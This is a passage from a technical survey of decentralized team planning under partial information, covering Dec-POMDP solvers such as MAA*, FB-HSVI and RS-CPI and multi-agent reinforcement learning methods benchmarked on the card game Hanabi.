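| Dec-Tiger | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 729 | 20 |
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | about 4.8 million | 4,520 |
| Hotel | 2 | about 59,000 | 4 |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 729 | 441 |
| Firefighting | 2 | 729 | 729 |

The first row is easy to check. If both agents listen, the noises they hear give them information about the tiger. Each of the other eight joint actions opens a door, which resets the problem and leads to the same occupancy state. In the firefighting problem, every plan leads to a different occupancy state, so the planner gains nothing. At three steps, Oliehoek's program ran out of memory on both firefighting and recycling because the distributions take up so much space. The solvers in the next section have to deal with this growth.

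Delayed sharing lies between the extremes. Oliehoek points out that with a delay of $k$, each step resembles a Dec-POMDP with horizon $k$ that starts from the latest state belief everyone can compute. The number of plans to consider is then doubly exponential in the delay rather than in the whole horizon.

### When an agent can forget

The coordinator's problem shrinks if agents can discard private information without lowering the team's value. Oliehoek describes a test for this from earlier work on *lossless clustering*. Two of an agent's histories are interchangeable if they give the same probabilities for the state and the other agents' histories together:

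$$P(s,\bar o_{-i}\mid\bar o_i)=P(s,\bar o_{-i}\mid\bar o_i').$$

Here $\bar o_{-i}$ is the other agents' observation histories, and the probabilities are conditional on a particular past joint policy. If two histories pass the test, the agent has no reason to act differently after one than after the other, now or later.

In Dec-Tiger, suppose both agents have listened twice. An agent learns the same thing about the tiger and its partner from hearing "left, right" as from hearing "right, left", so it can merge these two histories. That leaves three cases instead of four, which reduces each agent's possible prescriptions from 81 to 27 and the possible pairs of prescriptions from 6,561 to 729. The merger would be wrong if someone had opened a door between the two noises, because only the later noise would then give information about where the tiger is now.

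Two histories that give the same belief about the state are not necessarily equivalent. When packets arrived at the radio devices together, a device could learn nothing more about its own buffer from the age of its packet, but the age did help it predict its partner's buffer.

Some problems pass the test whatever the agents do. The two robots trying to meet on a grid, for example, need only their current positions. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) uses this to replace distributions over histories with a *state occupancy*, a distribution over world states alone. On a 10 by 10 grid, the state occupancy has 10,000 numbers, one for each pair of positions, however long the robots have been moving.

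Nayyar and colleagues give another example, in which every agent sees a central node, such as a base station, and each also has a local state that depends only on its own past and the centre's. The local states are independent of one another given the centre's history, and each agent needs only its current local state. Without such structure, keeping only the last few observations generally lowers the value of the best plan.

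### Plans without an end

Compression matters most when the horizon is infinite, because the coordinator can use a single rule forever only if each agent's private information stays within a fixed size. With discounting, the value of a public belief then satisfies

$$V(\beta)=\max_\gamma\Big[R(\beta,\gamma)+\delta\sum_z P(z\mid\beta,\gamma)\,V(\beta')\Big],$$

where $R(\beta,\gamma)$ is the expected immediate reward. The same function $V$ appears on both sides.

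If the agents keep every observation, $\beta'$ covers longer histories than $\beta$ does. The value functions on the two sides of the equation then differ, and each further step requires another, so the calculation never reduces to an equation in a single function. Delayed sharing avoids this problem because old data leave private memory as new data arrive. The problem remains when agents share only their actions, which Nayyar and colleagues single out as the exception among their special cases. It also remains when agents share nothing, unless their memories are limited.

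Even when agents have limited memories and the coordinator follows a fixed rule, an agent may respond differently to the same memory at different steps. Its response also depends on the public belief. If nothing is public, this belief still changes over time, on a schedule that the team can work out in advance. Two radio devices that cannot hear each other might therefore take turns, with one sending at odd steps and the other at even steps.

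### What agents know without being told

So far, public information has meant data that the sharing rule puts on record. Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019), in *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems*, let the coordinator use anything that the agents can all work out, even if nobody has published it. They use Witsenhausen's general model, where each decision maker acts once. If $J_r$ stands for everything that decision maker $r$ can tell from its information, the common knowledge at decision $t$ is

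$$C_t=J_t\cap J_{t+1}\cap\dots\cap J_T,$$

which is whatever the current decision maker and all later ones can tell.

One of their examples has three agents who act in turn. A number from 1 to 5 is drawn at random. Agent 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Agent 2 cannot tell 1 from 3, or 2 from 4. Agent 3 receives agent 1's observation and another of its own, which together identify the number. No observation reaches all three agents, so a coordinator that relied on shared data would have no information, even though all three agents can tell whether the number is 5.

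When agent 2's turn comes, only agents 2 and 3 have yet to act. Agent 3 knows the number, so it also knows what agent 2 saw, and agent 2's observation is common knowledge between them. With two actions each, the prescriptions shrink as follows:

| Agent | Prescriptions using shared data only | Prescriptions using common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 |

This version does not need a shared record that never loses data. Fewer decision makers remain at each turn, so every remaining member can still determine anything that all of them could determine before. The method therefore applies to any finite team whose members act in a fixed order. Nayyar and Teneketzis also estimate how much computation it saves over brute force. With four decisions, two actions, and two possible values for each new public and private observation, their formulas give about 10¹⁸ joint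 policies for brute force and 4,680 evaluations for the dynamic program.

The gain depends on there being something that all the agents can work out. If there is nothing, the coordinator must again plan without observing anything, and Nayyar and Teneketzis concede that their method then "appears to have limited value". Even rare errors can destroy this common knowledge. If agent 2 mistook a 5 for another number even once in a million draws, the agents could no longer all tell whether the number was 5, and the coordinator would lose its only observation at the first turn.

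## Algorithms that compute a team plan

The coordinator approach turns a team problem into a search over prescriptions, but the search is still very large. Planning algorithms take the model, the starting distribution and usually the horizon as input, and return a joint policy. They differ in which parts of the search they skip and whether they still guarantee the best plan.

### Searching a tree of partial plans

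Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA∗*, adapted A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs. Their algorithm, multi-agent A* or MAA*, dates from 2005. It builds joint policies one time step at a time and gives each partial joint policy $\varphi$ the score

$$F(\varphi)=V(\varphi)+H(\varphi).$$

$V(\varphi)$ is the exact expected reward for the steps that $\varphi$ covers. $H(\varphi)$ is an optimistic bound, a number at least as high as anything the team could earn in the remaining steps. The search then repeats four operations:

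1. Take the partial plan with the highest score.
2. Extend it by one step, choosing an action for every history each agent might have by then.
3. If an extension covers the whole horizon, compare its value with the best complete plan so far, and discard every partial plan that scores no higher than the better of the two.
4. Stop when no partial plan scores higher than the best complete plan.

The simplest bound assumes that the agents see the true state from then on, which leaves a Markov decision process that is easy to solve. A tighter bound assumes that they see the state only once and communicate fully afterwards. The tightest of the three also assumes that they see the state once, but it is computed by solving the remaining Dec-POMDP with MAA*.

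Take Dec-Tiger with three steps. Agents who always saw the tiger could earn 20 on each of the last two steps, so the simplest bound is 40. Agents who learned its position only once could open the treasure door for 20, but the tiger would then move and they should listen for −2, so the tightest bound is 18. The possible first steps score as follows:

| First step | Expected reward | Score with bound 40 | Score with bound 18 |
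|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | 38 | 16 |
| Both open the same door | −15 | 25 | 3 |
| One opens a door, the other listens | −46 | −6 | −28 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −60 | −82 |

The best complete plan starts with listening and is worth 5.19. Under the looser bound, plans in which both agents open the same door first score 25, which is more than 5.19, so the search still has to examine them. The tighter bound lowers their score to 3, so the search can drop them unexamined, removing over a million of the 4.8 million joint policies.

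Szer and colleagues evaluated 105,228 policy pairs with the looser bound and 105,066 with the tighter one. The difference of 162 equals the number of two-step plans that begin with both agents opening the same door (81 for each door). The difference is small because nearly all the work comes at the last step. For four steps, the tighter search evaluated about 880 million pairs, and the longest runs took several hours.

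MAA* returns an optimal plan if it finishes. It can also report the best plan found so far while it is still running, and on a small channel-sharing problem it found the optimum within minutes. Proving that a plan is optimal can take much longer, and for longer horizons the search usually runs out of time or memory before it finishes.

### Fewer histories and smaller steps

A three-step plan for Dec-Tiger has about 43 million extensions to a fourth step. If both agents have only listened, lossless clustering merges each agent's eight possible histories into four cases, which leaves 6,561 extensions. Clustering does not reduce the number of extensions if no two histories are equivalent. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) builds this clustering into the search and updates the clusters at each step instead of starting again. It also generates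 extensions one at a time, starting with the most promising.

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) also splits each extension into smaller choices. Its algorithm, RS-MAA*, fixes one agent's action for one cluster of histories, rescores the partial plan, then moves on to the next cluster. A node in Dec-Tiger then has at most three children instead of millions, and the search can abandon a poor extension after fixing a few actions. But the tree is deeper, with up to 30 choices for a four-step plan. The algorithm computes its recursive bounds only when it needs them, and its result is still exact. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* extends RS-MAA* to teams with intermittent communication.

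To handle long horizons, Koops, Junges and Jansen gave up the guarantee of an optimal plan in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (2024). Their algorithm, PF-MAA*, lets agents remember only their last few observations and caps how many partial plans the search may explore at each stage. A separate search computes an upper bound on the optimum by assuming that the agents learn the state every few steps. The user therefore gets a plan and a limit on how much better any other plan could be.

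In the box-pushing benchmark, two agents can each push a small box alone or push a large one together for a bigger reward. For horizons up to 100, PF-MAA* found plans within 1% of the upper bound. But it can miss a good plan because of the cap or the short memory. In a comparison in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026), it reached only 8.36 on eight-step Dec-Tiger, while an older solver had found a plan worth 12.22.

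### Planning over occupancy states

That older solver, FB-HSVI (Dibangoye and colleagues, 2016), searches over occupancy states. It relies on a property that Smallwood and Sondik proved for single-agent beliefs in 1973. For any fixed plan for the remaining steps, the team's expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities in the occupancy state. The best achievable value is the maximum of these functions over all such plans. A solver can store some of the functions and use them to compute a lower bound on the value of any occupancy state, including ones it has never visited.

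FB-HSVI also keeps an upper bound. It follows promising plans forward from the start, then updates both bounds, and can stop once they are close enough to guarantee a plan within a chosen distance of the optimum. To keep the occupancy states manageable, it groups similar histories and uses finite windows of them. Sinha and colleagues point out that using these windows can lower the plan's value if an older observation matters. The running time is still exponential.

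Each update, or *backup*, must find the best prescriptions for one occupancy state. For the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, that means choosing among 43 million pairs of prescriptions. Solvers can use integer programming to avoid listing every pair, but the worst case remains doubly exponential.

Peralez and colleagues choose one agent's prescription at a time. In principle this doesn't change the result, because the best pair is also the best first prescription followed by the best reply to it. But it makes each backup much easier. Each stored linear function represents a fixed plan for everything not yet chosen, and against a fixed plan, an agent can pick its best action for each history separately. With eight histories and three actions per agent, each stored function requires 24 comparisons per agent, or 48 for the pair.

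The planner now makes one decision per agent per step, so planning for five agents over ten steps takes 50 decisions in a row. Each backup takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored functions, but both can grow enormously, so the method doesn't contradict the NEXP-completeness result.

The algorithm keeps a single linear function for each decision. In every round, it moves forward through the decisions, usually choosing the prescription that looks best and sometimes a random one. It keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse plan to escape a local optimum, then works backward through the decisions to update the functions. The result is guaranteed to approach the optimum in the limit, but this guarantee doesn't bound the plan's quality after any given time.

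With an hour on one processor core, the sequential version found a plan worth 2,366 for box pushing over 100 steps, compared with 1,895 for the simultaneous version, which chose both prescriptions together. The sequential version also found a plan worth 185.5 for seven recycling robots over ten steps. With seven robots, the simultaneous version ran out of time even over two steps.

### Planning while the team acts

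If some information is public, the planner can work directly in the coordinator's POMDP. *Point-based* methods choose a sample of public beliefs the team might reach, back up only those, and store one linear function for each. The quality of the plan depends on whether the sample includes the beliefs that matter. Tang, Nayyar and Jain published such a method in 2023, but Sinha and colleagues note that the published results cover only small problems with short horizons.

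A team can also plan as it goes, from the public belief it actually has. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, do this with a simulator instead of explicit probabilities. Before each action, every agent runs the same procedure:

1. Draw a possible state and set of private memories from the public belief.
2. Simulate the future from there, choosing a joint prescription at every step.
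3. After many simulations, select the joint prescription with the best average result and apply your own part of it.
4. When new public data arrive, rebuild the belief from simulated situations that would have produced the same data.

In step 2, the algorithm picks the joint prescription $\gamma$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(h,\gamma)+\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,\gamma)}}.$$

Here $\bar V(h,\gamma)$ is the average result so far of using $\gamma$ after public history $h$, and $N$ counts how often the simulations have reached $h$ or tried $\gamma$ there. The second term is large for prescriptions with few trials, so the search keeps returning to them. All the agents use the same random seed, so they build identical trees and select the same prescriptions.

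If the public belief is exact, the estimated values converge to the optimum as the number of simulations grows. In practice, the belief is a finite sample of simulated situations. Zhang and colleagues used 400, so if the public data had a probability of one in a thousand, finding 400 situations that match it would take about 400,000 draws. The tree also needs a branch for every joint prescription.

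In the test problem, two people defend a computer network and share their alerts and actions one step late. Each defender has two actions and a private memory with four possible values, which makes 256 joint prescriptions. Only 16 are needed, because the private memory includes the defender's last action, which the defenders could recompute. More simulations lowered the cost in this example, though the example is very small.

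### Plans with a limited memory

Other methods may not find the best plan, and they often restrict what each agent can remember. The simplest method improves one agent's policy at a time and guarantees at most a person-by-person optimum. Nair and colleagues used this method in their 2003 algorithm, JESP.

*Memory-bounded dynamic programming* works backwards from the last step and keeps a fixed number of *policy trees* for each agent, which are complete plans for the steps that remain. To add an earlier step, it tries every first action with every way of attaching the stored trees to the possible observations. It tests the resulting pairs of trees on beliefs that simple forward simulations reach, and keeps the best. Running time grows only linearly with the horizon, and an early version handled Dec-Tiger with 100,000 steps.

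The planner scales poorly with the number of observations. With two actions, two observations and five stored trees, each agent has 2 × 5² = 50 new trees, and the planner must compare 2,500 pairs. With five observations, each agent has 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 new trees, which makes about 39 million pairs. In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2012) build full branches only for the most likely observations and fill in the others by local search.

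They prove that ignoring observations in this way lowers the value by at most

$$T^2(1-\varepsilon)(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

where $T$ is the horizon and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest total probability that the retained observations ever have. The bound is loose. Two plans can never differ by more than $T(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ anyway, so for 100 steps it tells us something only if the ignored observations have a total probability below 1%. It also doesn't cover the loss from storing so few trees.

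For problems without an end, planners often use a *finite-state controller*, a small machine whose current node determines the agent's action and whose next node depends on the observation. Bernstein and colleagues alternate between adding nodes and applying changes that shrink or improve the controllers without lowering their value. With discounting, this method would get as close to the optimum as desired in finite time, but the computer usually runs out of resources first. They also found that random choices can help an agent with little memory escape a harmful loop, and that a shared random source lets agents coordinate their random choices without sharing observations.

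### What risk-seeking policy iteration guarantees

Sinha and colleagues fix the size of each agent's memory in advance, often at two possible values. A policy maps each combination of observation and current memory value to an action and the next memory value. Their algorithm, RS-CPI, begins with random policies and sweeps from the last step to the first, improving one agent's rule for one step at a time.

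Ordinary best responses can easily settle on a poor plan. Suppose two agents choose once, with these rewards:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2 | −10 |
| **Agent plays B** | −10 | 6 |

If both start by playing A with probability 0.9, A is worth 0.8 to the first agent and B is worth −8.4. The agent switches fully to A, the partner does the same, and they stay at 2. RS-CPI instead starts with a risk-seeking score for an uncertain reward $X$,

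$$\frac1\lambda\log E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

which gives extra weight to high rewards. With $\lambda=1$, A scores about 1.9 and B about 3.7. The first agent now chooses B, the partner follows, and the team earns 6. The algorithm gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, where the score becomes the ordinary average. It also mixes each new rule with the old one, so that the agents don't commit themselves too early.

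On box pushing with 20 steps, the full method reached 469, while versions missing one or both parts reached between 115 and 158.

The convergence theorem shows that, for a fixed $\lambda$, the score never falls and the process approaches a plan in which no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step. While $\lambda$ is positive, this score is the risk-seeking one, so the average reward may drop. The theorem does not limit how far the final plan is from the optimum.

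The final plan need not even be person-by-person optimal. Suppose an agent would benefit from storing its first observation and using it later, but its current policy always leaves the memory blank and ignores it. Changing only what the agent stores gains nothing, and neither does changing only how it uses the memory. The algorithm tries one change at a time, so it misses an improvement that requires both changes to the same agent's policy. On Dec-Tiger with 20 steps, RS-CPI got 31.58 with three memory values but only 30.69 with four, although an agent can always leave the fourth unused.

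### When only the start is uncertain

In some problems, only the starting situation is random. For example, robots crossing a damaged building may not know which passages are blocked, but their movements always succeed, and when they reach a passage they can see for certain whether it is blocked. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (Yang You, Alex Schutz and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for such problems, called Iterative Deterministic POMDP Planning (IDPP).

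IDPP first gives each agent a controller that is good if all the others can see the state. It then improves one controller at a time until the value converges. With the other controllers fixed, the remaining agent faces a POMDP with no randomness after the start, so each observation can only rule out possibilities. A specialised single-agent solver uses this property. The method again guarantees only person-by-person optimality, and only if the solver finds true best responses. It doesn't apply if actions can fail at random or sensors are noisy.

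In one benchmark, two agents look for routes through a grid with 14 passages that may be blocked. The problem has over 10 million states, and each agent has about 1,830 possible observations. IDPP achieved an average return of 873 in about 28 minutes, compared with 531 in about 69 minutes for the best competing planner. MAA* ran out of memory on a version with only 2,600 states and a horizon of ten.

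### Choosing a method

Exact search suits short horizons. Beyond about ten steps, it is rarely practical and approximate solvers take over. Sinha and colleagues and Peralez and colleagues report these values, with the number of memory values for RS-CPI in brackets:

| Benchmark | Steps | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | Sequential planning | RS-CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 20 | 28.75 | 29.12 | 30.37 | 31.58 (3) |
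| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 170.91 | 152.04 (4) |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 308.78 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 (2) |
| Box pushing | 20 | 458.10 | 474.97 | 470.43 | 474.25 (4) |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 255.18 | 253.93 (3) |

Sequential planning had up to an hour for each problem. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that FB-HSVI and PF-MAA* find plans faster than RS-CPI. The longest horizon in their comparison is 2,000 steps, for the recycling robots, where PF-MAA* and RS-CPI both reach a value of about 6,155.

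None of the four solvers found the best plan for Dec-Tiger with 20 steps. The team could follow the three-step plan four times, ignoring earlier observations each time, and then follow the eight-step plan worth 12.22. That gives 4 × 5.19 + 12.22 = 32.98, more than any value in the first row. Even a solver that can reach the optimum in theory may stop well short of it.

The size of a problem is also a poor guide to its difficulty. RS-CPI's agents still earned 2,229 on box pushing with 100 steps when they had no memory, compared with 2,421 with four memory values. On Dec-Tiger, which has only two states, the agents without memory lost 123.

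Having many possible observations can rule out a method even for short horizons. An agent with two possible observations per step has four histories after two steps, while one with 1,830 has over three million. With that many histories, the planner must either merge equivalent ones, if they exist, or use controllers that don't require listing them.

If information becomes public often, the team can replan from each new public belief and has few prescriptions to compare each time, but it may as well compute the whole plan before it starts if nothing becomes public.

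## Learning a team plan from experience

All of these planners need a model of the problem before they start. In *reinforcement learning*, agents instead improve their policies by trial and error. They act, see how much reward the team gets, and become more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. *Deep* reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, which can respond to situations that never came up in training, so it is usable for problems with too many situations to list.

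Learning is harder for a team than for a lone agent. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) describes a moving-target problem, in which the best policy for each agent changes as the other agents learn. Learning is harder still when agents signal to each other, because an agent that tries a new action also changes what the others can infer from its actions.

### Hanabi

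Much of the research uses Hanabi, a card game that two to five people play as a team. There are five colours, with ten cards in each. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a pile in each colour from 1 up to 5 and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

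On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out every card of that kind in one partner's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a hint token.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its pile, the team scores. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends when the piles are complete, when the team has no lives left, or one round after the deck runs out. Under the standard rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

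Every hint, discard and play is public, and each player's private information is the partners' hands. A two-player game can start with any of about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands. The player whose turn it is could see any of nearly 10 million hands, and a prescription assigns one of 20 actions to each, so the number of possible prescriptions has about 13 million digits.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposes two tests, one in *self-play*, where the players can agree on conventions beforehand, and one with unfamiliar partners. The scores below are all for self-play.

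### A neural network as coordinator

Foerster and colleagues brought the coordinator into deep reinforcement learning with the Bayesian Action Decoder, first released in 2018. The decoder tracks a public belief over the players' hands and chooses a prescription for the player whose turn it is.

Nobody could write down a full prescription, but nobody needs all of it. The network takes in the public belief, the other public information and one hand that the partner might hold, and gives a probability for each action. The probability of a whole prescription $\gamma$ is then a product over all the possible hands $p$:

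$$\pi(\gamma\mid\beta)=\prod_{p}\pi_\theta\big(\gamma(p)\mid\beta,p\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.

The shared random seed turns these probabilities into a single prescription. Suppose that for a certain hand the network assigns a probability of 70% to a red hint and 30% to a discard, and the seed supplies 0.42. Since 0.42 is below 0.7, both players can work out that the prescription for this hand is a red hint. The acting player looks up only the actual hand, while the partner looks up many possible hands to find out what the action reveals. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high scores become more likely.

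### The belief over hands

An exact public belief would need a probability for every combination of hands. Foerster and colleagues keep separate probabilities for each card instead. There are ten cards in the two hands and 25 kinds of card, so about 250 numbers are enough. The probability that card $i$ is of kind $f$ is

$$b_i(f)\ \propto\ \Big(C(f)-\sum_{j\neq i}b_j(f)\Big)\,H_i(f)\,L_i(f).$$

$C(f)$ is the number of copies of $f$ that have not yet appeared in public, and the sum subtracts the expected number of those copies among the other cards. $H_i(f)$ is 1 if the hints so far allow card $i$ to be $f$ and 0 otherwise. $L_i(f)$ measures how well card $i$ being $f$ explains the players' actions. Because each probability depends on the others, the algorithm recalculates them repeatedly.

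To update $L_i(f)$ after an action, the algorithm draws thousands of possible hands from the current belief and checks which action the prescription assigns to each. It then multiplies $L_i(f)$ by the fraction of hands with card $i$ equal to $f$ that lead to the observed action.

Separate probabilities for each card don't capture how the cards depend on each other. Suppose the players' actions show that exactly one of two cards is the red 5, and each card has a 50% chance of being it. Treating the cards as independent gives a 25% chance that both are the red 5, which is impossible because there is only one, and a 25% chance that neither is. The algorithm discards impossible hands when it draws its sample, but that still leaves a one-in-three chance that neither card is the red 5.

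The coordinator's plan is therefore no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The team can still coordinate, because players who use the same samples make the same error. Foerster and colleagues also mix in 1% of a belief that ignores what actions reveal. This keeps the updates stable and prevents an unexpected action from completely ruling out a card that the hints allow.

### Exploring without confusing the partner

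A learning agent has to try actions that don't look best, or it may never discover better ones. The usual method is to act at random with some probability $\varepsilon$. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how this makes actions harder to read. If an agent has $A$ actions and otherwise follows prescription $\gamma$, the probability of action $a$ given private information $p$ is

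$$P(a\mid p)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1[\gamma(p)=a]+\frac{\varepsilon}{A}.$$

The last term is the same whatever the agent's private information is, so it blurs what the action reveals. Take the first rescuer from the earlier example, whose signal is right 80% of the time. The rescuer's prescription is to follow the signal, and the partner sees the rescuer enter the left door:

| Probability of a random choice | Probability that the victim is on the left |
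|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The Bayesian Action Decoder randomises the prescription instead of the action. The seed might select "follow the signal" or "go against the signal", but both rescuers know which, and the first rescuer carries it out exactly. The team can therefore try unusual prescriptions without making any action less informative.

Foerster and colleagues first tested the Bayesian Action Decoder on a two-turn game. Each player gets one of two cards, and the second player sees the first player's action before acting. The team can always get 8 points by ignoring its cards, but it can be sure of 10 only if the first player signals its card. The decoder clearly beat an ordinary learner that adjusts action probabilities directly. But Hu and Foerster later matched the decoder's average of about 9.5 with two agents that learned separately, each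 using a simple table of action values. Success in this game therefore doesn't show that a team needs an explicit public belief.

### What the Bayesian Action Decoder achieved

In two-player Hanabi, the Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 24.174 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. FireFlower, the best hand-written program at the time, averaged 23.37. The best known average for players who cheat by looking at their own cards was 24.9. Some shuffles make 25 impossible even for them.

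The players got much of their information from conventions. The public belief had about 40% less uncertainty about the hands than a belief based only on card counts and the literal content of hints. For example, a red or yellow hint came to mean that the partner could play their newest card, and the partner did so on the next turn over 80% of the time. This was useful because players usually know least about their newest card.

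David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, examined some of the games and found the play very strong early but weaker near the end. In one game, a player who could have played a card gave a hint instead. The hint mainly made the partner's belief less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4.

The public belief accounted for only part of the score. Foerster and colleagues also trained a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory of the game so far, using the card counts and hints but no belief based on actions. It averaged 23.919, about a quarter of a point less than the agent with the public belief.

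The score of 24.174 also depends on a lenient rule that lets teams keep their points after losing all their lives. The Bayesian Action Decoder averaged 23.917 under the standard rule, which it had not trained for. Hu and Foerster's separately trained agents reached 23.97 under the standard rule in their best run.

### Later methods and current scores

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder does not use an explicit public belief. During training, each player takes an action, which may be random, and also shows its partner the action it considered best. The partner can therefore learn to interpret the intended action while the team continues to explore. After training, players always take the action they consider best, so they no longer need the extra signal. The method averaged 24.08 in its best run.

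*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) improved on this with SPARTA, a method that searches during play. The players start with an agreed policy, the *blueprint*. If only one player searches, that player knows how the partner will respond to anything, because the partner follows the blueprint. The searcher therefore faces a single-agent POMDP. Before each turn, the searcher samples hands that fit everything seen so far, simulates each possible action with everyone following the blueprint afterwards, and chooses the action with the best average result.

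If both players searched independently, they would misread each other, because each would interpret the other's actions as if they came from the blueprint. They therefore both run the same search with the same random seed, for every hand the acting player might be looking at. When there are too many possible hands, they postpone the calculation until later hints and plays have ruled most of them out. With a limit of 10,000 possible hands, players using a hand-written blueprint could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one player searched.

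With the Simplified Action Decoder as the blueprint, having one player search raised the average score from 24.08 to 24.53, and having both search raised it to 24.61. Searching adds considerable computation. With the hand-written blueprint, a game took about 2 hours on one processor core if one player searched and about 90 hours if both did.

Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot make the blueprint much worse, given enough simulations. If $T$ is the number of turns, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores, $A$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulations per turn, then

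$$V(\text{search})-V(\text{blueprint})\ \ge\ -\frac{2T\Delta A}{\sqrt N}.$$

The bound is very loose. With 65 turns, 25 points and 20 actions, the players would need over four billion simulations per turn to rule out a loss of more than one point. The search with one player and a hand-written blueprint used about 150,000 simulations in a whole game and still raised the average score by more than a point.

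*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) keeps training the policy during play and reaches 24.62. Over 2,000 games, the difference from SPARTA is well within the margin of error.

SPARTA's joint search still has to cover every hand consistent with the public record. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that methods built on public information need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Their system, Ataraxos, uses a second neural network to predict the hidden cards from what one player knows. The player samples hands from this network, simulates some actions, and adjusts the trained policy slightly for the current turn. When both players search this way, the average score is 24.65.

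*Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) describes the system that now has the highest two-player score, which it achieves without searching during play. Its network keeps a separate history for each colour and each number, and compares these histories with one another at every step. It averages 24.78, about 0.12 below the figure for open hands. A recurrent network with over ten times as many parameters, but the same training and the same computation per move, played a perfect game 73.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the new design. Much of the latest gain therefore comes from how the network organises the history, and none of it comes from an explicit public belief.

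These are the two-player scores under the standard rule:

| Method | Year | Search during play | Average | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 2019 | No | 23.92 | 58.6% |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2019 | No | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| SPARTA | 2020 | Both players | 24.61 | 75.5% |
| Further training during play | 2021 | Both players | 24.62 | 75.9% |
| Ataraxos | 2025 | Both players | 24.65 | 77.5% |
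| Field-Time Transformer | 2026 | No | 24.78 | 84.7% |

Fan and Farina also report 24.96 for three players, 24.95 for four and 24.86 for five, which they believe are the best published results. But *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists higher scores for four and five players, 24.96 and 24.94, for a hand-written program combined with SPARTA.

That program uses a code that lets one hint inform every partner at once. In a simple version, the players agree on a rule that turns any hand into a number from 0 to 7, which could indicate which card to play. The player giving the hint adds up the partners' numbers, divides by 8, and gives the hint that stands for the remainder. Each partner can see the other partners' hands, so they can subtract those numbers to work out their own. The code is much less useful with two players, since there is only one partner to inform.

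### Training together and acting separately

These systems all use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Agents may pool information while they learn, for example in a simulator, but afterwards each acts only on its own information. Training can therefore use the cards hidden from a player to improve that player's policy, even though the policy can't take those cards as input.

A common way to do this is with a central *critic*. One network, the *actor*, chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the team should expect. If the result beats the estimate, training makes the action more likely, and if the result falls short, less likely. For agent $i$, the change in the weights is proportional to

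$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid h_i)\,\big(G-V(x)\big),$$

where $h_i$ is what the agent has seen and done, $G$ is the reward the team went on to earn, and $V(x)$ is the critic's estimate. The team doesn't use the critic after training, so $x$ may include everything that is hidden from the agent.

Suppose a team at its current skill level averages 24 points on half the deals in a card game and 18 on the other half. A central critic, which is given all the cards, predicts 18 for a bad deal, so a score of 19 counts as a success. A critic given only the player's information might predict 21, so the same score would count as a failure. These errors average out over many games, but the central critic gives a less noisy signal.

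### Dividing one value among several agents

Other methods learn *action values*, which estimate the total reward the team can expect after each joint action. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and no agent can pick the best one alone because none knows the joint history. *Value factorisation* therefore builds the team's value from a separate function $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for each agent.

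The simplest method, known as a value decomposition network, adds these functions together. A later method, QMIX, combines them with a neural network that also sees the state during training. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *SACHI*, give the condition that this combination has to satisfy:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i}\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every agent }i.$$

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's, so if each agent chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$, together they maximise the team's estimated value.

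The condition fails when the best action depends on what the partner does. Take the two office robots, which each choose once between the large bin, a small bin and recharging:

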